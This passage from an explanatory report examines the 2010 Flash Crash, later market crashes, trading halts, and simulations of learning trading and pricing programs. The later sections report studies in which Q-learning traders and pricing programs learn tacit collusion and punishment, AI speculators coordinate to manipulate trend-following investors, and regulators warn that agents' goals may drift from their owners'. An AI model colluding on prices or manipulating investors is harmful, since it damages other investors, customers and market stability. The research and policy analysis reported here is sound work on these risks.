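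The trading records fit this description. On the normal days, the 16 accounts did 34% of all aggressive selling, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price fell a tick. On 6 May, their share of the selling just before these falls dropped to 39%, as other fast traders took a larger share, but the falls were more than three times as frequent as on an average earlier day.

In a 2014 revision of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016 is more careful. It reports that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell, and it explicitly draws no causal inference from the regressions, because prices and holdings affect each other.

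That caution is justified because an unchanged trading rule can do more damage in a thin market than in a liquid one, so the traders could have worsened the crash without changing their behaviour. A test on 13 minutes of data could also miss a real change.

Evidence from the stock market supports the same conclusion. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms did 40% to 50% of share trading by value that day, about their normal share, and took as much liquidity as they provided. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they shifted towards aggressive selling, roughly in line with everyone else. He rejected both the view that these firms caused the crash and the view that they steady prices.

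### Trigger, amplifiers and market structure

Explanations of the crash can focus on the trigger that started the fall, the amplifiers that made it bigger, or the market structure that let those reactions spread. In the staff report, the trigger is Waddell & Reed's order, which arrived in an already unsettled market. The amplifiers are the program's volume rule, the high-frequency traders' reselling and the withdrawal of liquidity providers. The structure includes tight links between futures and shares, stub quotes, and firms' separate trading pauses, which began at different moments. Some rival accounts dispute the trigger, while others accept it and add an amplifier.

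### The seller and the exchange object

The order had drawn suspicion by May, when the regulators' preliminary findings identified a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Waddell & Reed said that month that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The staff report's explanation does not depend on intent.

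The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the order's importance the day after the report appeared. It argued that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising, and other traders did not know the order's total size.

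Berman replied that the investigators had known from the start that the program's individual sales did not line up with the price moves. They thought the order affected prices indirectly, by changing what other traders did, and that this effect took several minutes to spread through the market.

The 5% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will account for less than 9% of the current minute's volume whenever trading is speeding up. If the program kept to its rule, a share below 5% means that volume was growing by more than 80% a minute. CME Group was right that most sales in those minutes came from others, but that does not show what prompted the others to sell.

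Total volume is a poor benchmark for the size of Waddell & Reed's order, because it counts the same contract each time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues looked separately at accounts that mainly bought or mainly sold over the day. As prices fell, the sellers sold about 84,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of 34,000. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 in that time. Without it, the two sides would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same, though others would surely have behaved somewhat differently. The order was large on this measure, but it was only about 42% of the net selling, so Waddell & Reed was far from the only firm selling.

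### Did arbitrage break down?

Finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked at the links between markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains their idea that a large seller in one market normally reaches buyers in all of them, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller and quickly resell elsewhere. If arbitrage weakens, the seller reaches only local buyers, and the price can drop sharply.

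To detect such a breakdown, they measured how far prices for the same asset differed between trading venues. The differences became unusually large seconds before the crash, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 index shares that fell most. Yueshen's INSEAD Knowledge article, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

The breakdown was costly for Waddell & Reed, whose trading records the two researchers obtained. The firm sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the low, when the E-mini was recovering more slowly than SPY. At one point the E-mini's lowest selling price was more than 1% below the price buyers were offering for SPY. Yueshen puts the firm's loss from the poor prices at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of the order's value, and calls the firm a victim of the crash.

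This seems to contradict the staff report, in which arbitrage spread the fall. Both accounts can be true if arbitrage worked at first and then weakened. The staffs suggested that in the last seconds arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough. But arbitrage did not stop entirely. In the data of Kirilenko and colleagues, a broad group called Opportunistic Traders bought about 31,000 more contracts than it sold as prices fell, nearly the whole difference between what long-term sellers sold and what long-term buyers bought. The most active traders in this group were probably arbitrageurs.

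It is also hard to tell whether broken arbitrage caused the crash or resulted from it. Prices that move very fast will briefly differ between venues, and arbitrageurs may withdraw because a crash has started. The price gaps came first, which supports the theory, but only by a few seconds in a decline that had already lasted minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, the full study, fairly calls its evidence "suggestive". It makes a good case that broken arbitrage amplified the crash, but a weaker one that it triggered the crash.

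### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading in order to mislead others. He had allegedly placed large sell orders in the E-mini book a little above the market price, where nobody would accept them. Other traders would see many apparent sellers and lower their own prices. The government alleged that this contributed materially to the crash, and its experts argued that large imbalances between buy and sell orders affect later prices.

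Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the roughly four months he had already spent in jail, plus a year of home detention. His plea establishes that he placed fake orders, but not how much they contributed to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues had tested that connection before the plea, using a millisecond-level record of every change to the E-mini's published order book. They confirmed that sell orders far from the market price had built up in the hour before the crash, as the allegations implied. They then used a sample of days to measure whether imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the market price predict price changes. They found almost no relationship, and any effect was minuscule. They concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash,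 and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result.

They did not claim to have ruled it out. An average over many days may miss what happened on one extraordinary afternoon. If some programs withdrew when they detected imbalances deep in the order book, Sarao's orders could have helped drive buyers away. Nobody outside the firms can check this, because the programs' rules are secret.

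Aldrich and colleagues preferred the staff report's explanation that a large, clumsily executed order in an unsettled market caused the crash. They supported it with a simulation in which such an order could cause a crash without any news. The risk of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders taking liquidity to slower investors.

Aldrich and colleagues were less sure about the recovery. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades reached the public data feed with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label these trades as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. The relabelling came shortly after the five-second pause, so either could have helped to end the fall. Aldrich and colleagues called the relabelling explanation preliminary. Berman's interviews are evidence against it, since most firms that supplied liquidity in shares used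 the exchanges' own data feeds and told the SEC that delays in the public feed had not been much of a problem.

### Which accounts make the crash emergent

If the staff report is right, the crash was an emergent outcome, though it is a close case. It was clearly not designed, because nobody built a program to crash the market. Whether Waddell & Reed's program would have crashed it alone depends on how fast the program sold. On the three previous days, the E-mini traded about 5,900 contracts a minute on average. At that pace, a program set to sell 9% of volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and take well over two hours to sell 75,000. The order took 20 minutes because of how much everyone else was trading.

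The third test, whether each rule was reasonable for its owner, is the hardest to pass. Waddell & Reed had used a safer method before, but chose to ignore price on a day when markets were already falling. But CME Group called the order consistent with market practice, and following volume is a common way to avoid disturbing a market. A limit on price would have been wiser, as it would have been for the two booksellers. The rule was careless but not senseless, because the firm had no particular reason to expect that volume would rise as buyers disappeared.

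Under Menkveld and Yueshen's account, the crash was also emergent if arbitrageurs withdrew because prices were moving too fast for them. If a technical fault instead cut the connection between markets, which Yueshen acknowledges can happen, the crash would have been closer to Knight Capital's accident.

Sarao's case is less clear, because he meant his orders to mislead and to move prices in his favour. But he was trying to profit from small movements, and a 5% fall would still have required thousands of other traders and programs to react as they did. Spoofing, though illegal, can also be a reasonable rule in the narrow sense used here, because it made him money. Even if his orders contributed to the crash, it was still largely emergent.

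The collapse in individual shares has the strongest claim to being an emergent outcome, and that claim depends least on who or what started the fall. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop trading, and Accenture shares traded at a cent only because many firms stopped within the same few minutes.

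## Traders reacting alike: later crashes, trading pauses and AI traders

The firms that stopped trading Accenture shares in May 2010 could stop together without watching each other because each had its own limit on price moves. This is a correlated reaction, in which several programs do the same thing at about the same time because they share a signal, a model, a source of data or a risk limit. In a chain reaction, or cascade, one program's trades trigger trades by the next.

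An invented example shows how a shared rule differs from a chain reaction. Ten funds own the same share, and each fund's sale lowers the price by $1. Bad news takes the price to $95. If every fund has a rule to sell at $95, all ten sell at once and the price drops to $85. Now suppose that one fund sells at $95, another at $94, and so on down to $86. Only the first fund reacts to the news, but its sale lowers the price to $94, which triggers the next sale, and the price again ends at $85. Gaps of $2 between the prices at which the funds sell would stop this chain reaction. A single buyer who took the first fund's shares would also stop it, but if all ten funds had the $95 rule, that buyer would still leave nine funds selling.

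Real sell-offs often combine the two. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives the example of portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that sold shares as prices fell. In October 1987, managers used it on $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The shared formulas made them sell alike, and their sales lowered the prices that the formulas followed.

A monoculture is a market in which many participants rely on the same or similar models, so they make the same mistakes or react together. The Amazon sellers who used RepricerExpress in 2014 were a small monoculture, because one faulty program cut all their prices. Using models from different suppliers may not reduce this risk much. Kohli cites research in which two leading language models' measures of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Traders can also react alike without a monoculture, since two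 firms with entirely different models may both have to sell when losses reach 15%.

### The American repairs after 2010

US regulators and exchanges first addressed the trades at one cent. Since December 2010, market makers have had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best prices, which is 8% for most large shares during most of the day. The rule ended stub quotes like those behind the Accenture trades.

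In April 2013 the exchanges began to introduce price bands for single shares, a system called limit up-limit down. A share cannot trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side, so with an average price of $40 it would have blocked any Accenture trade below $38. In the system's early years the band was twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close. If the lowest selling price drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest buying price rises to the top, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes and then restarts with an auction.

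Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow, slightly more than it fell in the 2010 crash. Under the new rule, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so the new rule would have halted trading that afternoon, but only after most of the fall.

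### Halts that hid the prices: 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares had fallen more than 8% overnight, American investors placed many sell orders before the market opened. The S&P 500 dropped about 5% within minutes. This was too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC's staff.

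Most of the paused securities were exchange-traded funds, which, like SPY, own a basket of shares and trade like a share. Market makers normally use arbitrage to keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, which requires current prices for the shares in it. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late and the bands paused others, so market makers could not reliably value the funds or offset what they bought. Many posted much lower buy prices or withdrew. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, when the index it tracks was down only about 5%.

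The pauses also slowed the recovery. If a fund reopened from a pause at a price far below its proper value, the system set the new band around that price. When buyers then pushed the price back up, it hit the top of the band and triggered another pause.

The distorted fund prices pass all three tests for an emergent outcome, and this time the safety rules were among the interacting programs. Pausing one share gives its traders time to think and does little harm to anyone else, but pausing hundreds at once removed the prices that market makers needed to value everything linked to those shares. The exchanges later changed how they reopen shares after a pause. The bands still partly worked, since the one-cent trades of 2010 did not recur.

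### Sterling's fall in October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar and recovered much of the loss within minutes. A January 2017 analysis by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, found no single cause. Few dealers were active at that hour. As the pound fell, traders hedging options on it had to sell more and stop orders triggered further sales, which added to the fall. Less experienced staff may also have used trading programs that did not suit such a quiet market.

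A trading pause seems to have made sterling's fall worse. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused its sterling futures early in the fall in price, but most currency trading takes place on many other platforms with no common pause. Dealers on those platforms used the futures price to guide their own quotes, and when it disappeared, many stopped quoting. The five-second pause of 2010 had worked under easier conditions, because it stopped all trading in the E-mini, the contract that other markets were following.

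The BIS described the fall as "a new data point" in a series of sudden moves in fast electronic markets, including markets whose size had once seemed to protect them. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the passage.

### What a pause can and cannot do

A pause gives buyers time to arrive and gives people time to check whether a price is real, but it does not give anyone a reason to buy. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% rule halted US share trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 closed below the level that triggered the halt. The news was bad and investors wanted to pay less for shares, so the lower closes don't mean the rule had failed.

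Traders may also rush to sell before a pause stops trading. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide rule, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. On 7 January shares fell 5%, triggering the pause, and the fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The two thresholds were probably too close together, since anyone still holding shares after the pause had little time to sell.

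Many crashes are too small to trigger a pause. Bellia and colleagues searched trading in 37 large French shares during 2013 for moments when the price trended strongly in one direction compared with its usual variation. They found 148 flash crashes, none of which triggered the Paris exchange's price limits. On 25 June, for example, the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in about 15 minutes and then partly recovered. No ten-second move during the fall was unusual for that day. Price limits tight enough to catch this crash would also interrupt a lot of ordinary trading.

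The French data showed which type of trader placed each order. According to Bellia and colleagues, most of the crashes began with high-frequency trading by investment banks and their clients. Market makers whom the exchange rewarded for supplying liquidity then made the falls worse, especially when several shares fell at once. Some sold, while others contributed mainly by changing their quotes. The buyers were slower traders. The researchers think the market makers' fear of trading against someone better informed outweighed the exchange's reward. As in 2010, the firms reacted alike because each was protecting itself from the same danger.

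This seems to conflict with Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as the E-mini fell. The French study covers many more crashes, but they were much smaller and in single shares, so both findings may be right.

### AI traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also become alike through learning. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market with a few informed traders, each run by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In every round, the programs receive the asset's value and choose how much to trade. Other investors trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders.

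The informed programs face a dilemma much like the widget merchants'. When the asset is worth more than its price, each can profit by buying a lot, but large purchases raise the price and reduce everyone's profit, so they would earn more together if each bought less. The programs learned to hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate, and they earned more than competing traders would.

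They did so in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the price showed fairly clearly whether someone had traded too much. The programs learned to trade lightly, and to trade aggressively for a while after a suspicious price move. This counts as tacit collusion because it made cheating unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for such punishments to work, but the programs still traded lightly because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order lost money through bad luck, a program lowered its estimate of how profitable large orders were and stopped placing them. It then had no new results to correct the estimate, even though large orders were usually profitable. After a lucky gain, the program repeated the order, and the later results corrected its estimate.

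Dou, Goldstein and Ji call these routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the second, programs that use the same method all make the same mistake and profit from making it together. This leaves other investors with less liquidity and less accurate prices. The study shows that this can happen with simple learning programs in a simulated market, but not that trading firms' programs do it.

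Later research by Dou and Goldstein, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), examines how informed AI speculators that plan ahead could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, if a share is worth $100, speculators whose buying raises the price to $102 may attract followers who push it to $106. The speculators can then sell to those followers. Buying at $102 makes sense only for a trader who plans the later sale, and the strategy works better if the other speculators don't sell first.

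### When AI wealth managers sell together

Kohli studied AI agents that manage ordinary investors' savings. He simulated a market of 20 large US shares in which the agents' trades moved prices on top of real returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of every share, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents are sets of formulas, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how closely their views agree.

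Each agent's view has a part common to all AI models, a part specific to its own model's provider and a part specific to its client. With a very large number of clients, the agents' views are as varied as those of this many independent investors:

*N* = 1 / {(1 − *h*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]}

Here *h* is the share of the variation in views that comes from the client, and ρ is the share of the rest that is common to all providers. *H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. It measures how concentrated they are, and equals 1 if there is only one provider. Kohli used 0.4 for *h*, 0.48 for ρ and 0.66 for *H*. The value for *H* came from data for September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. The result is about 2.0, meaning that millions of agents would have views about as varied as those of two people. Even an unlimited number of equally sized providers would raise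 the result only to 3.5.

In Kohli's simulations, such a monoculture did not cause market-wide sell-offs. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading pushed the market down by at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Dividing the clients equally among ten providers made almost no difference. When agents acted on strong views, the fall was smaller with a single provider (1.44%) than with fully independent views (2.05%).

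This is because an opinion about one share mostly moves money between that share and others. Agents with the same opinions crowd into the same companies, but risk rules are what make them sell across the whole market. In the model, half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve theirs after a loss of 15%. Agents with completely different opinions can hit these limits on the same day. Speed also matters, as agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from an older type of automated adviser, which held the same views but reviewed clients monthly on staggered dates.

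Concentration did matter when a model was wrong. Kohli fed some agents a falsely pessimistic signal for five days and compared the market with an otherwise identical one that had no false signal.

| Agents receiving the false signal | Largest resulting fall |
|---|---|
| 10%, one of ten equal providers | 0.19% |
| 40%, the largest provider to businesses | 0.67% |
| 80%, the largest consumer provider | 1.05% |
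| All agents | 1.22% to 1.28% |

Using many providers therefore limits the damage from one faulty model, but not from false news that reaches all of them.

The simulation also helps separate correlated reactions from chain reactions. Suppose every 1% fall makes agents sell enough to lower the price by a further κ%. An initial fall then grows to 1/(1 − κ) times its size, which is double if κ is 0.5 and five times if κ is 0.8, and it never ends if κ is 1. But in Kohli's main simulations κ stayed small, because each extra sale moved the price less than the one before. A measure of fragility that left out κ forecast later falls as accurately as one that included it. This suggests that most of the danger came from agents reacting alike to the same volatility rather than to each other.

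The most useful remedies made the agents' rules less alike. Varying their risk limits reduced the worst falls by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both with a cap on the agents' trading on heavy days reduced them by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. All the simulations already included the 7% market-wide halt. Kohli considers such halts necessary but says they "act late".

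He also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they did not deepen the final low, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the market reached it.

These figures could change considerably under different assumptions. The model has no arbitrageurs who might buy what the agents sell, and it works in whole days, so it cannot represent a crash like the one in 2010. The finding about concentration also depends on the provider shaping only an agent's view of each stock, while all agents use the same kind of formula for risk. If one language model decided for millions of clients when to leave the market altogether, its market share would matter much more, as the false-signal test indicates.

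### Warnings from the Bank of England

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding, in which traders all move the same way, as something to monitor. The parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In a letter published in April 2026, the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations of AI risks, including herding that could worsen sell-offs, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported.

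Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, wrote the letter. In *Agents of change*, a speech given that June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their goals drifted from the ones their owners had set. She did not report any sell-off that such agents had caused.

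The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of building public-policy goals into agents, and of using a kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a speech listed among the Bank of England's *Speeches*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). His 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* had already raised the risk of a brittle and highly correlated market, as summarised in FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*. Later in November 2026, the Financial Policy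 Committee warned that liquidity could come under pressure when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The evidence for these warnings is uneven. Market makers using programs much simpler than AI agents have repeatedly withdrawn together in crises, but the evidence of collusion between AI traders comes mainly from simulations such as Dou, Goldstein and Ji's. A kill switch would also need careful design. If AI agents came to supply much of a market's liquidity, switching them all off would remove buyers as well as sellers, and traders in linked markets could lose the prices they rely on, as they did in 2015 and 2016.

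## How learning programs come to hold prices high

Economists had found much the same behaviour in simulated pricing programs before Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders. A standard theory of repeated competition explains how this behaviour can last.

### When tacit collusion can last

Tacit collusion requires that each widget merchant stay at $22 because it expects a price cut to start a price war. A program may instead charge a high price because it has learned badly, in which case any rival, or the program's own owner, could profit by correcting the mistake. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give an example from 2008, when Waltman and Kaymak simulated sellers that chose how much to produce. Sellers with no memory of past rounds produced even less than sellers with a memory, so prices were higher. But a seller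 without a memory cannot punish a rival for what it did in an earlier round, so those high prices were probably an error.

Whether the threat of a price war is strong enough to deter undercutting depends on three profits per round and a discount factor. Let *M* be a seller's profit when both charge the monopoly price, *D* its profit in a round when it undercuts a rival who is still charging that price, and *N* its profit when both charge the competitive price. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. Suppose that after any price cut both sellers charge the competitive price forever, a punishment economists call a grim trigger.

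- Holding the price earns *M* + δ*M* + δ²*M* + …, which equals *M* / (1 − δ).
- Undercutting earns *D* once and *N* in every later round, which equals *D* + δ*N* / (1 − δ).

Holding is at least as profitable as undercutting if

δ ≥ (*D* − *M*) / (*D* − *N*)

The numerator is the one-time gain from undercutting, and the denominator is that gain plus *M* − *N*, the loss in each later round. For the widget merchants, *D* is $162, *M* is $144 and *N* is $128, so the threshold is 18/34, or about 0.53. A merchant who values a dollar in the next round at more than about 53 cents today does better by staying at $22.

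Most simulations of pricing programs use a test market that Calvano and colleagues set up. Two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit, and seller 1's share of all potential customers is

*q*<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/0.25</sup> / (e<sup>(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/0.25</sup> + e<sup>(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/0.25</sup> + 1)

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. As with the widgets, a cheaper seller attracts many of the other's customers but not all of them.

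| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete (*N*) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price (*M*) | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 |
| Seller undercuts as profitably as it can (*D*) | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.412 |

These profits give a threshold for δ of just under 0.4. Real sellers are far above it, since a firm that discounts profits by 10% a year and reprices daily has a δ of about 0.9997.

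The condition therefore shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. Competing in every round is also stable, at any discount factor, and so are many prices in between. To reach high prices, the sellers have to settle on the same price and the same response to cheating without discussing either. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) cites economists who doubt that this is realistic without some illegal communication. The simulations test whether trial and error can replace that communication.

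### How Q-learning works

Q-learning, which the simulated traders also used, stores its estimates in a table. In the test market, a program can charge any of 15 prices, and its memory holds the prices both sellers charged in the last round. The table has a row for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of last-round prices and a column for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit, discounted by δ, from charging that price in that situation and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate.

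A round has four steps:

1. The program finds the row for last round's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks one at random.
3. It receives its profit and observes the rival's price, which determines the row for the next round.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

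The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5.00. The program earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the next row is 5.20. The new experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

The term for the next row lets a program learn to avoid price wars. If the rival responds to price cuts by cutting its own price, the estimates in the row that follows a cut will become low. These lower the estimate for making the cut, even though the cut itself earns a good profit. A program with no memory would have only one row and could not learn this.

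The program needs random choices because if it always picked the price that looked best, it would never discover that another was better. Random choices also cost money, so the program makes fewer of them over time. The chance of a random price in round *t* is e<sup>−β*t*</sup>, where β controls how quickly the chance falls. With β at 0.000004, the value in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the chance is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

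Q-learning eventually finds the most profitable response to a rival that follows a fixed rule, under fairly mild conditions. There is no such guarantee when two Q-learners compete, because each one's rival keeps changing as it learns. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to see what happens.

### Prices that fall and climb back

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs compete at 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to about 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Each program was set to maximize only its own long-run profit, with a δ of 0.95. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 rounds with little experimentation and several million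 with a lot. At the midpoint of the α and β ranges, the average was 850,000 rounds.

The researchers measured the outcome with what is now often called the collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

Δ = (average profit − *N*) / (*M* − *N*)

An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. Prices can be below the monopoly level and still produce an index this high. If both sellers charge 1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each earns 0.323 and the index is 0.87.

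The programs reached high profits with various pricing patterns. Both settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the main experiment's sessions. In others, they charged different constant prices or repeated a short cycle of prices. In about half the sessions, each program's rule was the best possible response to the other's. In the rest, the rules were close to the best response. Across all sessions, responding imperfectly reduced a program's profit by only 0.2% on average.

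To test whether punishment supported these prices, the researchers stopped the learning and forced one program to undercut for a single round. From the next round, both programs followed the rules they had learned. For example, if both had settled at 1.78 and the researchers force one down to 1.58, its profit for that round rises by 0.032, to about 0.355. In the next round, the rival cuts its price by 13%, to about 1.55, and the program that undercut also charges about 1.55 instead of returning to 1.78. Each now earns about 0.254, so in this round alone the program that undercut loses 0.069 compared with its profit at 1.78, about twice what it gained. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven rounds of the cut.

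Across all sessions, the forced price cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, it lowered the price-cutting program's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. The researchers never observed a grim trigger, a rule that responds to a single price cut by keeping prices low forever. While programs are still experimenting, one of them will soon cut its price by chance, and such a rule would then leave both stuck at low prices.

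After the smallest forced cuts, both programs lowered their prices further than the researchers had forced the first one to, before raising them again. This is evidence that the prices were not merely drifting back to their resting point after a disturbance, because a system doing that would not start by moving further away. However, Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that economists dispute whether such prices reflect real coordination or too little exploration.

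The high prices pass the first two tests for an emergent outcome. Nobody told the programs to collude, and one program alone would not keep its price high. Against a shop that always charged 1.78, a Q-learner would eventually settle at around 1.6, because the shop would never retaliate. Whether the prices pass the third test is less certain. Maximising long-run profit is a reasonable goal for a seller, but few owners would accept hundreds of thousands of rounds of partly random prices to reach it.

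### Sellers who take turns

In the test market, both sellers choose their prices at the same time. Klein thought this unlikely for real programs, which update at different times and can read the rival's current price. In his simulated market, two sellers of identical goods take turns setting prices, and each price lasts two periods. The goods cost nothing to supply, all buyers choose the cheaper seller, and total sales are 1 minus the lower price. Each program responds only to the rival's current price. There are seven possible prices from 0 to 1, so each program's table has 49 cells.

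The monopoly price is 0.5, at which each seller earns 0.125 a period. A seller who undercuts to the next price down, one-third, takes the whole market and earns 0.222 until the rival responds. The incentive to undercut is therefore much stronger than in Calvano and colleagues' market. Still, after 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could earn more by changing its rule. In 241 of these runs, the sellers earned the full monopoly profit.

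Klein then forced a price cut in those 241 runs. Prices spiralled down, and the program that had cut first lost money overall. After a few periods, the price jumped back to 0.5 in a single step. Because these jumps happen at different times in different runs, their average looks like the gradual recovery in the other market.

The result changed when Klein gave the programs 25 prices to choose from. Almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. In most, the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. Within a run, the same program always made the jump, which was costly to it and benefited the other. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark, but stable collusion had depended on the programs having few prices. Calvano and colleagues' result was more robust to a similar change, with an index of 0.70 when programs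 had 100 prices.

### Impatience, more sellers and a changing market

If punishment keeps prices high, they should fall when sellers care little about the future. This happened in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the index dropped from above 0.80 to 0.16 as the discount factor δ fell to 0.35, slightly below the threshold for a grim trigger. Even 0.16 overstates the remaining collusion, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available and sellers who charged the next price up would already score about 0.12. Programs without a memory also priced almost competitively. These results are good evidence that most of the extra profit came from an ability to punish, although the index rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the theory does not predict. The researchers think that changing δ also affected how well the programs learned.

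More sellers make collusion harder, because each has more customers to gain by undercutting. With four sellers in the same market, Lee calculates that each earns a profit of about 0.08 at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller who undercuts three rivals at the monopoly price can earn about 0.36, which raises the minimum δ needed to sustain collusion from just under 0.4 to about 0.56. A program with a δ of 0.95 is still far above that minimum. In the simulations, the index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of the decline came from poorer learning, since a fourth seller expands the table to more than 750,000 cells. When the researchers gave three programs more time to experiment, the index recovered to about 0.75.

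Differences between the sellers lowered the index less than changes in who was competing. The index was still 0.71 when one seller's cost was only a quarter of the other's, but it fell below 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. Punishments also became mild in that case, and undercutting was often profitable. Since real markets gain and lose sellers, 0.85 is probably close to an upper limit for programs of this kind.

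### Platforms that steer buyers

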